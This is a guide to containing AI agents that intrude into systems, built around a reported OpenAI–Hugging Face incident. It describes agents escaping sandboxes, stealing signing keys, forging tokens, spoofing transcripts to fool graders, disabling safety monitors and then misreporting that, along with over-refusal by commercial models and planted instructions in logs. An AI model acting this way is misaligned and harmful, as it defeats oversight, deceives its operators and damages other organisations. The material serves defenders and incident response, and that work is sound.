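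Revoking a credential takes minutes and prevents new logins with it, but an intruder may have taken hundreds. At five minutes each, one person would need about 80 hours to replace the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI on July 19. Responders should start with credentials that can create others, such as administrator accounts and signing keys (the secrets that servers use to mark their own tokens as genuine). They can't undo a revocation, but they can issue a replacement credential, preferably after stopping whatever took the original.

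Revoking a credential stops every job that uses it. OpenAI's guidance on agent security recommends distinguishing each agent from its user and its task. If each agent also has its own credential, responders can cut off one agent without interrupting the rest. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials, which expire even if nobody notices the theft. Neither measure covers access that the agent obtained for itself. In the July incident at the UK AI Security Institute, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network providers and used a token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

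Isolating a host cuts its network connections but leaves it switched on. This stops lateral movement from that machine and cuts off any programs the agent left there, but the agent can still use stolen credentials from elsewhere. Everything else on the machine loses its connection too. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's worker machines. A company can probably replace machines like these without much trouble, but isolating a whole cluster may take a product offline.

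Restarting a machine is a poor substitute for isolating it. In July, agents replaced a trusted software image (the template from which a container starts) in Artifactory with one they controlled. If OpenAI's systems had restarted a container that used this image, the new container could have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

Stopping every run of one kind also stops copies, including any that nobody has noticed. This takes minutes with a tested command, but without one responders have to find each run. It also causes much wider disruption. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one. On August 18, about four weeks later, OpenAI said that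 a significant number were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the pause had evidently interrupted some of the research meant to make the models safer.

Locking away the model means moving its weights (the numbers that training produces) to restricted storage and removing other copies, so that nobody can start it again. Only an organisation that holds the weights can do this. It is slow because researchers may have saved many versions in different places. It also stops all work that depends on the model. It doesn't affect other models, or any accounts and programs the agents created.

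The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a team that has tested the action.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves open | Speed | Can responders undo it? | What it may break | Approve in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Its next commands | Programs it started, other copies, stolen keys | Seconds | Yes | A change in progress | Yes |
| Cut egress | Data theft and outside control | Internal systems, permitted services | Minutes | Yes | Downloads and outside connections | Yes, with named exceptions |
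| Withdraw a tool | Use of that tool | Substitutes, keys already copied | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Work that needs the tool | Yes |
| Revoke credentials | New logins with them | Open sessions, forged tokens, new accounts | Minutes for one, days for hundreds | No, but they can issue new ones | Jobs that share the credential | Yes, once owners have listed side effects |
| Isolate a host or cluster | Movement to and from it | Stolen keys used elsewhere | Minutes | Yes | Every service that runs there | Yes for replaceable hosts, no for clusters that serve customers |
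| Stop every run of one kind | All copies of that kind | Other kinds, programs left behind | Minutes with a tool, days without | Partly, since unsaved work is lost | Research and deadlines | Yes for tests, no for customer services |
| Lock away the model | New runs of that model | Other models, accounts left behind | Days | Yes, if they keep a copy | All work that uses the model | No |

The actions suited to advance approval are quick and mostly reversible, so a mistake wastes hours of work at most. Locking away a model takes so long that waiting for a manager's approval adds little delay, provided responders have already stopped its runs.

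### July 5 and 6: closing the known routes

OpenAI's first clean-up shows how several sensible measures can still leave an agent with a way to get back in. On July 5, responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, they also removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the parts of Artifactory they knew were vulnerable and restricted the requests agents could send it.

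Some of this worked, since three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6. But OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, date the earliest run in their records to about 21:00 UTC on July 7, so the new runs may have needed only about three hours to find a way out.

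The new routes didn't depend on the credential that responders had removed. OpenAI says that an agent rebuilt the message board with requests that needed no login. On July 9 Artifactory issued access tokens valid for a year, also without requiring a login. Agents then failed to obtain administrator rights, so the clean-up had made the service harder to take over. But on July 13 they succeeded through a different flaw.

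Responders had blocked particular ways of misusing Artifactory but left the sandboxes connected to it. To check a measure like this, a team can log in to a sandbox as an agent would, without the revoked credential, and try to reach other systems. Blocking all traffic to Artifactory would have closed these routes and any that nobody had yet discovered, but it would also have stopped agents from installing software from it. OpenAI blocked all traffic to Artifactory on July 20 and later removed it from the environment.

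### Why stopping one copy did not stop the group

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They reviewed transcripts and a copy of the message board and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and almost all of their data came from July 7 to 13. They did not examine the damage to OpenAI's own network on July 19, or how well the company investigated and responded. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found mistakes in its work. Their totals are more reliable than their accounts of individual agents. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to transcripts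 and estimated that their data covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Agents' findings could remain in use after the agents that made them had stopped. The agent that started the main board later met a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget. It sent the second agent a file of its findings, and the second agent then organised hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent after that would have made little difference. Some agents also planted small programs that sent information about the test's scoring system to the board after the agents had stopped running.

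An accident provides better evidence of what happens when most copies stop. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some external process killed them. OpenAI had received no alert, so this was probably not containment, but its effect was similar. Activity on the board fell sharply, yet the intrusion continued for another day and a half. That afternoon agents took more credentials from Hugging Face's workers in four cloud regions, and that night they used its private network to reach its source code. The remaining agents could continue because the group had already obtained access and shared it.

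OpenAI's planned tool for halting evaluations would let responders select them by type of workload, type of agent or task. In July, about 95% of the attacking agents ran the internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so halting only the research model would have left about 35 of the 700 running. Halting ExploitGym would have covered nearly all of them, because that was their task. To stop the agents that misused Artifactory in May during unrelated training runs, responders would have needed to halt every run that could reach Artifactory. The tool will work only if OpenAI labels each run when it starts with its model, its task and the systems it can reach.

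### July 19 to 29: finding what the agents left behind

The second clean-up was much broader. After responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19, they spent the first hours of July 20 removing what the agents had built. They terminated six pods (groups of containers) that models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Any of those accounts could have let an agent back in, even if responders had stopped every agent they knew about and revoked every credential that OpenAI had issued.

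Deleting the accounts was not enough either, because agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens. They took it on July 13 and left a copy where anyone on the network could read it, along with the material to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found these files and gave themselves administrator access. OpenAI points out that these agents didn't need to keep a program running inside Artifactory, because they could make a new administrator token whenever they wanted one.

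If responders had locked away only the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, the other model could still have used the files the agents had stored. To prevent this, a team has to replace the signing key, which also invalidates legitimate tokens and may interrupt every user of the service. It then has to search for notes, scripts and keys wherever the agents could write, including outside the company. At OpenAI, for example, the agents had stored files in an account on another organisation's platform.

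Besides blocking ExploitGym on July 20, OpenAI at first denied all outgoing traffic from the research sandboxes. It began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, with its database and storage. Shutting down the models took longer:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Staff report that all work using the research model's family has stopped, and OpenAI restricts access to the weights |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
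| July 29 | Staff find and shut down another saved version with little traffic |

OpenAI doesn't explain why it took another step on July 25 if all the work had stopped by July 23. One possibility is that the earlier report was incomplete, as it proved to be on July 29. Teams can check such reports against the computers' records of which model versions are in use. A version that is barely active is easy to miss, but it can do as much damage as any other once someone restarts it. OpenAI eventually moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

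### An order that saves evidence without delaying the stop

For an organisation's own agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Pause the agent and every run that shares its credential or task.
2. Cut their egress, but leave the route to the log store open.
3. End their sessions and revoke their credentials.
4. Isolate any host where an agent may have run code outside its sandbox.
5. Copy memory, then disks, transcripts and logs.
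6. Search for accounts, keys and programs left behind, disable them, and widen the pause if they lead to other agents.
7. Delete, rebuild and issue new credentials.

The first three steps should take minutes and could be combined into a single command. The pause comes before revocation because an agent that notices its key has stopped working may look for another. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, one considered creating a new token for itself and another posted on the message board that a key had stopped working. Wijk and colleagues found that several agents waited for access to return, so revocation didn't always make them more aggressive.

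The victim of an outside agent can't pause the agent, so responders have to start by isolating the affected hosts and blocking the intruder's connections. They should then revoke all known credentials at nearly the same time. Hugging Face also began replacing secrets that it had no proof were taken. That was reasonable, because the agents had disguised what they copied and investigators needed time to identify it. If someone has hijacked the organisation's own agent, responders should save a copy of the page or message containing the planted instructions before blocking it, since its author may change or remove it.

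Pausing and isolating usually preserve evidence, so responders can do both without waiting for a copy. In step 5, they copy memory first because running programs and decrypted keys may exist nowhere else, and a restart erases them. For an AI agent, the team also needs the text the model was working from and a record of which version was running. If copying fails, responders can leave the machine isolated and try again later. They shouldn't restore its connections or keep an agent running to get a better copy.

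Resetting a container can destroy part of the record. Many of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read had gaps, apparently due in part to resets. Some agents had tried to trigger a reset to erase evidence of their cheating.

It is also better to disable accounts and repositories before deleting them. OpenAI disabled the message repositories on July 20 and copied the board that day, which gave the independent investigators about 1.2 million entries to study. The agents' storage account on the other organisation's platform was even more useful. OpenAI preserved its files before removing them from public view, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. When the responders contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials after an intrusion into its own systems, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same agents.

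Hugging Face used similar evidence. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the agents' own logs, which were on a sandbox they had used, then matched these with records from its platform. If someone had wiped that sandbox as soon as the attack ended, the company would have had only its own records.

Locking away the model can also make an investigation harder. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the research model or test how it would behave under different conditions, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking it away may have been right while OpenAI was still finding copies. A team that keeps one copy in restricted storage can still allow carefully isolated tests later.

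### Keeping records where the agent cannot change them

A transcript is useful only if the agent can't alter it. During the July attack, agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Eventually they learned to break out of their container and replace part of the system that carried out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

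Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such changes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All of these were small, obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. More reassuringly, OpenAI's technical report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

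The two statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only attempts to change a record afterwards, which Wijk and colleagues never saw succeed. But Wijk and colleagues' evidence is more specific, because they describe false results in transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Responders should treat a transcript as a record of what the agent asked for and what its container returned, and compare it with network and host logs collected from outside the container. The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, which helped investigators find the false commands, but future agents may reveal less in theirs.

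Agents have also interfered with monitoring during ordinary work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes the October cases in which agents weakened OpenAI's alerts. On October 3, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, which had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts meant for the security team while it fixed a testing system. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI also found several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. Responders can't confirm that monitoring is working by asking the agent, because its answer may be false.

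A log collector on the same machine as the agent is also at risk. IT Brief UK describes a command at OpenAI that would have force-quit every process it had permission to end on one pod. The command timed out before it ran, but if it had run with permission to end the logging program, the log would have ended at that point.

It is safest to collect records outside the agent's container and send them directly to a separate store. The account that writes to the store should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the agent should not have access to any credential that controls the store. On July 19, AI agents at OpenAI stole the credentials of its security monitoring sensors, so a monitoring system also needs its own protected keys.

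### Stopping at once or watching longer

Some defenders prefer to watch an intruder before acting, so that they can find all its routes and close them together. This is justified only if what they learn outweighs the damage the intruder does in the meantime. OpenAI's first clean-up seems to support this approach, because responders acted within hours and missed the message board's significance.

Let d be the damage an agent does per hour and t the number of hours the team watches. Let g be the increase in the chance of finding every route, and R the cost of missing one. Watching is worthwhile only when:

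g × R > d × t

The faster an agent can do damage, the weaker the case for watching it. As an invented example, suppose two hours of watching would raise the chance of a complete clean-up from 50% to 70%, and missing a route would cost $500,000. Watching is then worth $100,000. If the agent does $500,000 of damage evenly over ten hours, it does $100,000 of damage in those two hours, and the team gains nothing by watching. If the agent could do all of that damage in the first hour, watching would cost $500,000, five times what it was worth.

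Watching the agent before stopping it is probably also less useful when the agent belongs to the organisation, because the team can pause it and still study its transcripts. The files that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face were also still there after responders had begun stopping the runs. With an outside intruder, defenders may have to learn from what it does next, so stopping it too early can leave them with little to study. Watching an outside intruder is therefore easier to justify, but only while it is slow and far from anything valuable.

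Defenders would also have to understand the activity while it was happening. Wijk and colleagues needed six days and about $400,000 in computing credits to study it, mostly from a single week, and they still weren't sure of some details. OpenAI left its agents running for eight days after a June 27 alert, but the extra time didn't give the July 5 responders a complete understanding of what had happened. This isn't a fair test of the method, because nobody was watching the agents to map the intrusion.

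As a compromise, the team can partially contain the agent by cutting egress, revoking real credentials and letting it continue on system copies that contain no real data. This may reveal which route it would try next, but building a convincing copy takes time. The isolation must not depend on controls that the agent has already defeated. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes twice on July 9 alone, so a team without separately tested isolation should keep agents that capable paused and study the records instead.

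## Containment carried out by software

Even a responder with full authority needs several minutes to wake up, read an alert and enter a command. Software can take the same action within seconds, and some intrusions are fast enough for the difference to matter. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* recounts a case that Microsoft described in November 2026, in which an AI agent went from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting data from a cloud service that protects secrets in five minutes. One case doesn't show how fast such intrusions usually are, but under a rule that gave someone ten minutes to answer a page, the data could have been gone before anyone looked.

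### From an event to a stop

An automatic response has five steps: software scores an event, a policy determines whether a response is within set limits, the action runs, a person is notified, and the action lapses unless someone confirms it. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes a design that covers most of these steps.

For the scoring, AWS recommends different measurements for each agent. A company might count the emails a support agent sends or the commands a coding agent runs. A monitoring service learns the normal range of each measurement and raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside it. A second monitor rates the quality of the agent's work, because a sudden drop can be an early warning.

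If an anomaly is severe enough, a rule starts a containment program, which takes three actions in order:

1. It copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to storage.
2. It attaches a policy that denies everything to the agent's role, the identity under which the agent uses AWS services.
3. It broadcasts a quarantine notice, so that other programs that depend on the agent can switch to a fallback.

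Unlike withdrawing a token, attaching a deny policy to an AWS role also blocks sessions that are already open, because AWS checks the role's permissions at every request. Responders can reverse the denial by removing the policy, and the role remains as evidence. But the denial doesn't affect keys the agent has stolen for other services, and if several agents share the role, they all lose access.

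The order of the first two actions is questionable because the agent keeps working while the program copies its memory. As in a manual response, the first step should be to pause the agent if the company can, and the program should deny access even if the copy fails.

A learned baseline adapts to normal variation, so if an intruder increases its activity gradually, the monitor may come to treat that activity as normal. Signals with few innocent explanations, such as use of a decoy credential, should therefore trigger containment whatever the baseline shows.

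AWS sets a severity threshold, but its guidance doesn't cap how many agents the program may quarantine or list any it must leave alone. A quarantine lasts until responders lift it, and AWS recommends requiring more than one person to approve the release.

AWS also recommends testing the procedure every quarter. On September 20, OpenAI was relying on an automatic stop that didn't happen, so it isn't enough to check that the program exists or even that it ran. A better test is to send a harmless request under the agent's role and confirm that the system refuses it. The same check could run after every real containment and page a responder if the request succeeds.

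### Three degrees of automation

Software can recommend an action and wait for approval, act after a delay unless a person objects, or act at once. The choice depends mainly on how much damage a mistake would do and how easily responders could undo it.

| Degree | Suitable actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends | Shut down a customer service, isolate a cluster that serves customers, lock away a model | Nothing happens until someone answers |
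| Software acts unless a person objects | Stop every test run of one kind, isolate a replaceable host, revoke a credential that several jobs share | The agent keeps working during the delay |
| Software acts at once | Pause one agent, cut its egress, withdraw a tool, deny its own role | A mistake takes effect before anyone can catch it |

A single incident can use all three. For example, software could pause the agent immediately, isolate its host ten minutes later if nobody objects, and recommend that a manager shut down the service the host runs.

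Many automatic rules only help people decide. Microsoft's *Configure Automated Response Rules for High-Risk AI Activity* suggests sending prompt-injection incidents straight to a specialist and giving analysts a checklist for agent anomalies. It also suggests suppressing incidents from known test agents during scheduled exercises. That is risky because such a rule might have hidden OpenAI's port-sweep alert of June 27, which came from an authorised test. A safer rule would suppress only alerts about targets the test is allowed to attack.

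The middle degree is useful at night because the stop goes ahead if nobody responds. OpenAI's plan to terminate evaluations when nobody answers a page is an example. The countdown has to run separately from the paging system, or one failure could disable both. The delay also has to be shorter than the time an intruder needs. In Microsoft's five-minute case, a ten-minute objection period would have ended too late.

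In August 2026 OpenAI said that its end goal was fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues. This is reasonable for its own tests, because the harm from a wrongful shutdown is lost research time. In October Microsoft introduced Guardian Agents, which monitor other AI agents and can restrict their access or contain them, according to *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026). Restricting access is often a better first automatic step than a full stop, since the agent can continue the harmless part of its work.

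### What figures on speed and error would have to show

Most claims about the speed of automatic containment come from companies that sell it. AWS says that its design isolates agents within minutes of detection, whereas manual quarantine can leave an agent running for hours, but this is a goal of the design, and the guidance reports no trial of it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product that Blackpoint Cyber, a security company, launched in July 2026. The company says the product can contain "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own, but that term doesn't indicate how often the product is wrong.

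A buyer needs three figures: the time from the first harmful act to an effective stop, the share of harmless activity that the software stops, and the share of harmful activity that it misses. Vendors can make the time look shorter by measuring it from the alert.

Small trials can also make the error rate look better than it is. Suppose a vendor runs its product on 300 harmless tasks and it stops none of them. By the rule of three, the true rate of wrongful stops is probably below 1%. A company with 10,000 runs a day could still have up to 100 wrongful stops daily. To show that the rate is probably below one a day, the vendor would need about 30,000 harmless runs without an error.

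The company can collect this evidence by letting the software recommend actions for a few months before allowing it to carry them out. Responders note whether they agree with each recommendation, and the company then automates only the actions with a good record. The trial should include staged attacks because, if no intrusions occur, the company can measure how often the software would interrupt harmless work but not how often it would miss an intruder.

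Access rules that don't depend on detection can reduce the number of decisions the software has to get right. Eurasia Review argues for enforcing them where the data is stored, so that the system refuses an unauthorised request before anyone has identified a threat. An intruder with a valid credential could still use the access it grants.

### When the defence causes the outage

Security software has caused serious outages when there was no intruder. After an update on April 21, 2010, McAfee's antivirus software misidentified svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as a virus and quarantined it. Many computers running Windows XP lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

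On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to the rules its software uses to detect attacks. An error in the update made the software read memory it should not have, and because the software ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole machine crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Machines that had already crashed often couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, and airlines, banks and hospitals had to suspend services.

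The CrowdStrike case is evidence about updates, not containment decisions, but automatic containment has the same two weaknesses. A faulty rule can cause the same mistake on thousands of systems before anyone notices, whereas a responder handling alerts one at a time usually has a chance to notice the pattern. Software that cuts a machine off from the network may also block the command to reconnect it. A company should therefore try new containment rules on a small group of systems first and keep a separate route for reversing them.

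### Provoking a defence on purpose

An intruder can also cause an outage by making the defences react to harmless systems. In the oldest version, a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a customer's username can lock that customer out.

AI agents give attackers more ways to disrupt a company's services by triggering automated containment. For example, AWS suggests measuring a support agent's outgoing email volume, among other things. An attacker who sends the agent thousands of questions could push that volume far outside its normal range. The containment program might then deny the agent all access, which would take the company's support offline without the attacker breaking into anything.

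The average number of agents out of action is the rate at which the attacker triggers quarantines multiplied by how long each quarantine lasts. If an attacker triggers six an hour and responders reverse each in half an hour, three agents are down on average. If nobody can approve reversals from Friday evening to Sunday evening, 288 are down by Sunday evening. Requiring two people to restore an agent is sensible, but both then have to be on call at weekends.

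Four limits reduce the damage from both provoked and mistaken containment, though an intruder can exploit each of them.

A cap limits how many systems the software may contain in a given time. If a faulty rule treated 40% of a company's 10,000 daily runs as hostile, the software would stop 4,000 runs a day without a cap. With a cap of 20 an hour, it would reach the limit in about seven minutes and page a responder. However, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and a cap of 20 agents would have left nearly all of them running. Counting tasks or credentials is better than counting agents, because most of those agents were taking the same test. An intruder could also use up the cap with decoys before starting the real attack, so the software should always page someone when it reaches the cap.

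A list of protected systems keeps the software from shutting down systems the company can't do without. McAfee's update would have done much less harm if the software had been unable to quarantine core Windows files. But an intruding agent can also hide in a protected system. OpenAI might well have put Artifactory on such a list, since so many research jobs needed it. The agents used Artifactory as their main route out. Each protected system therefore needs a more limited automatic action, such as refusing requests from the suspected agent while continuing to serve everyone else.

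Time limits prevent a mistaken quarantine from lasting until someone remembers to lift it. However, several of the agents that lost access to Hugging Face waited for it to return, and other intruders could wait out a time limit in the same way. The company can keep a test agent contained until someone releases it. If the agent serves customers, then after an hour the software could replace a full stop with read-only access, and restore the rest only with a person's approval.

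Quick reversal is the most useful of the four because it makes every mistake cheaper. If a needed pause prevents $500,000 of harm and a needless one costs $5,000, then under the cost formula for stopping an agent, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that it is needed is above about 1%. If a needless pause costs $500, that threshold falls to about 0.1%. An intruder may get hold of the command that reverses containment, so no agent's credentials should permit running it.

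Anyone on the internet can send an agent more messages, but an outsider would find it harder to make the agent log in with a decoy credential. The agent's own actions should therefore be the main trigger for immediate containment, and a rise in incoming traffic should at most lead to a recommendation.

### AI tools that refuse to help responders

Responders also use AI for slower work, such as finding out what an intruder did. At Hugging Face, the automation failed at this work because the commercial models the company tried first largely refused to analyse the attacker's log. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

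Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and ran it on its own machines. Agents using the model rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. This setup also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, whereas a commercial provider would have received them if it had accepted the requests.

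The intruder was working under fewer restrictions than the investigators, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals of cyber requests for the test.

Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* points out that this advice serves Hugging Face's business, since it hosts open models. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs reported the same problem as Hugging Face, telling SC Media that he still used the older Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

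Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, measured how common such refusals are. His team at Scale, an AI company, examined 2,390 real requests from students defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition.

| Type of request | Outright refusals |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
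| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The result for log analysis seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience, but Campbell's other findings may explain why. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. The log-analysis requests in the competition contained few such words, whereas Hugging Face's log contained many. A company that tests its AI tools on an ordinary log may therefore wrongly conclude that they will work in an emergency.

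When Campbell's team removed statements of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), from requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Students in a competition may word requests differently from professionals, and newer models may behave differently, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, the result is a good reason to arrange permission with the provider rather than try to justify requests to the model during an incident.

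Rewording a request sometimes gets a model to do a task it has refused. Staff at the security company ExtraHop told TechTarget that many models refused to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw when the request named it. Most completed the task when the staff instead described the suspicious network traffic and gave step-by-step instructions, but one major model refused every version. Rewording is much less practical for 17,000 log entries than for a single flaw.

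### What providers have changed

By mid-July, OpenAI and Anthropic both had trusted-access programmes that gave responders a verified way around these safeguards, and OpenAI was already taking applications in June. Diana Kelley of Noma Security therefore went too far when she argued in July, as reported in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, that no leading provider offered one. But neither programme would have been much use to a company that first needed it during an attack. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the incident.

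Each company has since created an access level that explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. The table uses OpenAI's terms from November 2026 and the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* from early December.

| | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Anthropic, Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | By application, not automatic | By application, with a two-day target |
| After approval | Off until someone enables it | On most business products, an administrator must assign it |
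| Models with fewer refusals | Several, including GPT-6 Sol, but not Astra | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Data | Zero retention not included by default | Retention required, with some exceptions |
| Remaining refusals | Yes | Yes |

Access has improved since July, and about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval for OpenAI's programme by early September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). But approved responders still can't assume that a model will help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of one set of cyber requests and the Daybreak Blue version answered 2%. A defensive programme may be right to refuse requests for attack techniques, so responders should test the model on the material they expect to analyse.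 Anthropic's list also leaves out Fable, one of the two models that refused at Hugging Face.

Even a two-day decision, which is fast for an application, is slow when responding to an intrusion. If Hugging Face had applied when the agents first obtained secrets, at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, a decision exactly two days later would have come less than ten hours before the agents' last recorded action.

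### What to arrange beforehand

A company that wants to use commercial models should apply now, have an administrator turn on the access, and regularly run an old attack log through the models, because access can stop working unnoticed. Until December 15, 2026, Anthropic lets Defense Access users connect their software with keys that expire within seven days, so an emergency tool left unused for a month would fail. After that date, Anthropic allows no such keys. Companies that rely on an outside response firm should also check the firm's permissions, because Anthropic requires separate approval for work on customers' systems.

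The company also needs a model of its own in case the provider refuses or its network connection is down. Schmalbach, a software developer, points out that storing the model's weights isn't enough. Responders also need computers powerful enough to run it, an isolated place to keep hostile files, controls on who can use the model and a tested way to load the log. These computers should be outside the network that responders may have to isolate, or the first containment action could cut off the investigation.

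The model that analyses the logs will read text the intruder wrote, wherever the model runs. An agent could leave an instruction in a log for the model to ignore a certain account or to report that a healthy server is compromised. If the model could isolate servers, that instruction might be enough to cause an outage. The model should therefore only recommend actions, and responders should check its main findings against the original records before acting on them.

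## Intrusions that cross from one organisation to another

A company that has rehearsed all the measures described so far may still be unable to stop an outside agent, because doing so depends on organisations the company may never have dealt with.

### What each party can stop

In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said it had closed the two weaknesses that let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. It still didn't know which model had driven the attack or who was running it. It could contain the intrusion anyway because the fixes were all to its own systems and didn't depend on who or what was behind the attack.

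The agents kept running until OpenAI began to stop the test runs on July 19, just over six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. An agent that has lost its access can spend that time looking for another way in. If it had a 5% chance of finding one each day (an invented figure), its chance of success would be 26% within six days and 79% within thirty. To end that risk, someone has to stop the agent where it is running, and the victim first has to find out whom to ask.

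| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Block connections, revoke its own credentials, isolate its machines | Stop the agent |
| Agent's operator | Stop the runs, search its records for other victims | Revoke the victim's credentials |
| Model provider | Close accounts, refuse requests, see which targets the prompts name | Stop an agent that has switched to another model |
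| Hosting company | Suspend a machine, save a copy of its disk | Stop copies hosted elsewhere |

In July OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider. If a criminal group had rented the model, the group would have been the operator and OpenAI only the provider. If the group had instead downloaded an open-weight model, no provider could have closed its account.

A victim can get help without identifying the person responsible. A network address usually leads to a hosting company, which can suspend the machine and look up the customer who rents it. That customer may also be a victim. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly from an application belonging to a Modal customer, and they stored files in an account on a platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents got into four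 accounts on four services. Each service could have closed one of the agents' routes, but none could have stopped the agents from running.

OpenAI promised on July 28 to notify the owners of those services directly. Agents had first run commands in the Modal customer's application on July 9, so any owner who first learned of the intrusion on July 28 would have heard nearly three weeks after those commands.

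### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found they had the same case

The day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report gives the date as July 17. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under July 16, but it is based on a short conference talk, and the later report is probably more reliable.

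OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch three days before either knew that they were dealing with the same incident. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about its own network but had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials they had found in the Organization 1 account, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on July 21.

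Three separate clues matched, which made coincidence very unlikely. Any one of them might have prompted a search at OpenAI on July 17 if someone had passed it to the security team. Hugging Face's public disclosure included no hostnames or account names, though the company said its analysis had extracted such indicators. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, so Hugging Face may not have noticed it by July 17.

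The disclosure did contain a looser clue, describing a system that seemed to be built on a tool for security research and that used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI was running tests of that kind, and its logs recorded agents using Hugging Face tokens in May. A company that tests agents' hacking ability could make it a rule to search its outgoing traffic whenever an organisation reports an attack by unidentified agents. It wouldn't be led to that search by asking only whether its own data is safe, as any customer would.

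An earlier match couldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the attack there was already over, but it might have prevented the damage to OpenAI on July 19. To protect Hugging Face, the companies would have had to compare evidence during the attack. Hugging Face would have needed to recognise the hostname that weekend and reach someone at OpenAI with the power to stop a test.

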